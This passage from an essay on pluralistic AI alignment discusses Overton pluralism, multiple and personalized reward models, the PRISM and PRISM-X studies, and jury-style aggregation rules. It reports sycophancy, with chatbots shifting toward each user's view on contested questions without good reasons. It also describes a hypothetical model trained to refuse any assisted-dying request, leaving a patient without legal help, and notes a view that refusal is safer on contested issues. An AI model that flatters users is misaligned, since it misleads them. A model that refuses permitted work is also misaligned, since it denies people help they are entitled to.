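Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable at a given time. None of the three perspectivist methods produces Overton pluralism, though separate labels can help show which views to include. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second test would have admitted Calhoun's defence of slavery in 1837, so a developer needs a moral floor here too. The *Roadmap* allows further restrictions, such as safety.

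Halpern and colleagues extend soft labels to reward models in a way that could work for all three kinds. They train several reward models and weight them so that, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 7 to 5, a single reward model that scores the majority's choice higher has a squared error of (5/12)², or about 0.17. Two reward models that rank the answers in opposite orders, with weights of 7/12 and 5/12, match the split with no error.

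On four datasets, one of them with simulated annotators, a set of two to four reward models often matched how the annotators split better than any single all-or-nothing model could. This is a weak test, since an ordinary reward model can also represent a split such as 7/12 through the gap between its scores. The main advantage of using several reward models is that a developer can train a separate language model on each, then show users all the answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random.

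However, these reward models don't represent actual people or groups. Many different sets of outlooks would produce the same shares, so a deployer could not use the models to give religious annotators a seat. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested issues.

### Reward models for people, groups and juries

To model particular people or groups, a developer has to know who made each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that records this. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about their backgrounds, values and wishes for AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The organisers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their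 opening prompt and continued with the one they liked best.

Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to simulate letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 White Americans chose, Americans as a whole were more satisfied than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-White Americans were less satisfied. No model suited most people. Even the model most popular among Americans would be a user's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

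The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately White, Western and educated. They chose their own topics, so two people seldom judged the same answers. This makes it hard to tell whether they differ in moral outlook or just talked about different things.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a personal reward model predicts someone's choices better than a shared one. They gave each person *u* the score

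*r*(*u*, *y*) = *e*(*y*) · *V*(*w* + *δ*(*u*))

Here *e*(*y*) is a list of numbers representing the answer, *w* contains the weights everyone shares, *δ*(*u*) is how one person's weights differ from the shared ones, and *V* maps the weights to a direction in the space of answers. Setting every *δ*(*u*) to zero gives everyone the same reward model.

They fitted this to 200 participants in Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences from five countries. The typical participant had made 225 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 64% with a ready-made reward model to 67%, but removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either. With simulated people who had strongly opposed tastes, a person's own reward model was 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's, so the method can detect large differences that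 match its assumptions.

An experiment with real users supports the same conclusion. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The team had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a fourth on the same ratings with a learned representation of each person. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalized one was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings without those representations.

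In jury learning, by contrast, information about individuals greatly improved predictions. One possible reason for the difference is that people who compare chatbot answers often care about qualities they agree on, such as clarity, which may hide their moral differences. Personal preferences may also be real but hard to learn. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), current reward models fell far short of a near-perfect upper limit when predicting what particular users wanted. A developer concerned about moral disagreement should measure the benefit of personal models separately on contested questions.

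A developer who has a reward model for each juror still needs a rule for combining their scores. The *Roadmap* suggests a family of rules with one adjustable number, *α*:

*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *j*(*i*)^(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

where *j*(*i*) is juror *i*'s score for an answer and *n* the number of jurors. Suppose eight jurors give the "acceptable" answer 9 points and four give it 2, while all twelve give a balanced answer 6. With *α* = 0 the rule is the mean, and "acceptable" wins by 6.7 to 6. As *α* approaches 1 the rule becomes the geometric mean, and the balanced answer wins by 6 to 5.5. For very large *α* only the unhappiest juror's score counts, and it wins by 6 to 2. The developer's choice of *α* can therefore decide the answer, and the calculation assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

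In 2022, DeepMind researchers used rules of this kind to train a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on. There seems to be no public report of a major developer using personal or jury-based reward models in a released chatbot. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues report that commercial systems typically personalise their answers by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

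### When describing several views is not enough

A chatbot can often avoid a verdict by setting out several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a single small model to do this. But training on users' ratings can discourage such answers. PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers that disclaimed personal opinions, and even lower scores to refusals. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

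Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, explain how a chatbot can hide disagreement. It may agree with a supporter of assisted dying in one conversation and with an opponent in the next. Both views appear in its answers overall, but neither user sees the opposing one. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions without giving good reasons for the change.

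Describing views also can't replace a decision when the user asks the model to do something. If a terminally ill woman asks for help writing to her doctor to request an assisted death, the model either helps with the letter or refuses. If a foundation asks it to rank fifty grant applications, including some from campaigns for and against assisted dying, any ranking puts one campaign above another. The model could add a fair summary of both sides in either case, but the summary would not change whether the woman gets her letter or which campaigns get funded.

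A model can sometimes put off the decision by asking a question or referring the case to a person. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers fully recognised the problem and dealt with it suitably. The team wrote the prompts to expose this weakness, so the figure is poor evidence of how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

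### Who configures a language model's jury

At least three parties can do part of a jury-learning deployer's job when the system is a language model. The developer recruits the annotators, decides which answers they compare, merges their choices and sets limits on what the model will do. A business that builds a product on the model writes the system prompt. The user can ask for a particular perspective. When instructions from these parties conflict, developers generally put their own rules first, then the business's, then the user's.

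Suppose the Catholic hospital network and the patients' charity build their services on the same language model. The hospital uses its system prompt to tell the model to follow Catholic teaching, and a patient asks it to leave religion out. The model chooses between these instructions using an order of priority that neither the hospital nor the patient set. If the developer has trained the model to refuse any request connected with assisted dying, the charity can't get help with a patient's letter even where the practice is legal.

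The business and the user can therefore choose only among the perspectives that the developer allows. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise a business could instruct the model to produce racist abuse. But a limit that rules out one side of a reasonable disagreement imposes a single jury on every customer, and the developer's power to set such a limit doesn't give it the moral authority to do so.

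Instructions may also have less influence than training. *PRISM-X* participants preferred the models trained on preference data to the one given a description of them, although the experiment used fairly small models. If the same holds for moral perspectives, the developer's annotators will still shape the answers after a business or user asks for a different outlook.

Users have little chance of finding out who made the choices behind a model's answer. A patient who gets a refusal usually can't see the system prompt or learn whose comparisons trained the model, so she doesn't know whether to complain to the hospital or the developer. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that oversight has to cover the interface, the collection of preference data and the audits as well as the model. A developer could start by publishing who its annotators were and which moral questions it settles through the limits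 it sets, and by requiring businesses to tell users when a system prompt imposes a moral perspective.

Disclosure to users would still leave out people who are affected by an answer but never use the system, such as a nurse whose hospital asks her to assist in a death. She can't write the system prompt or steer the conversation. She has a say only if the developer recruits people like her as annotators, or if the developer or the hospital consults them before writing its rules.
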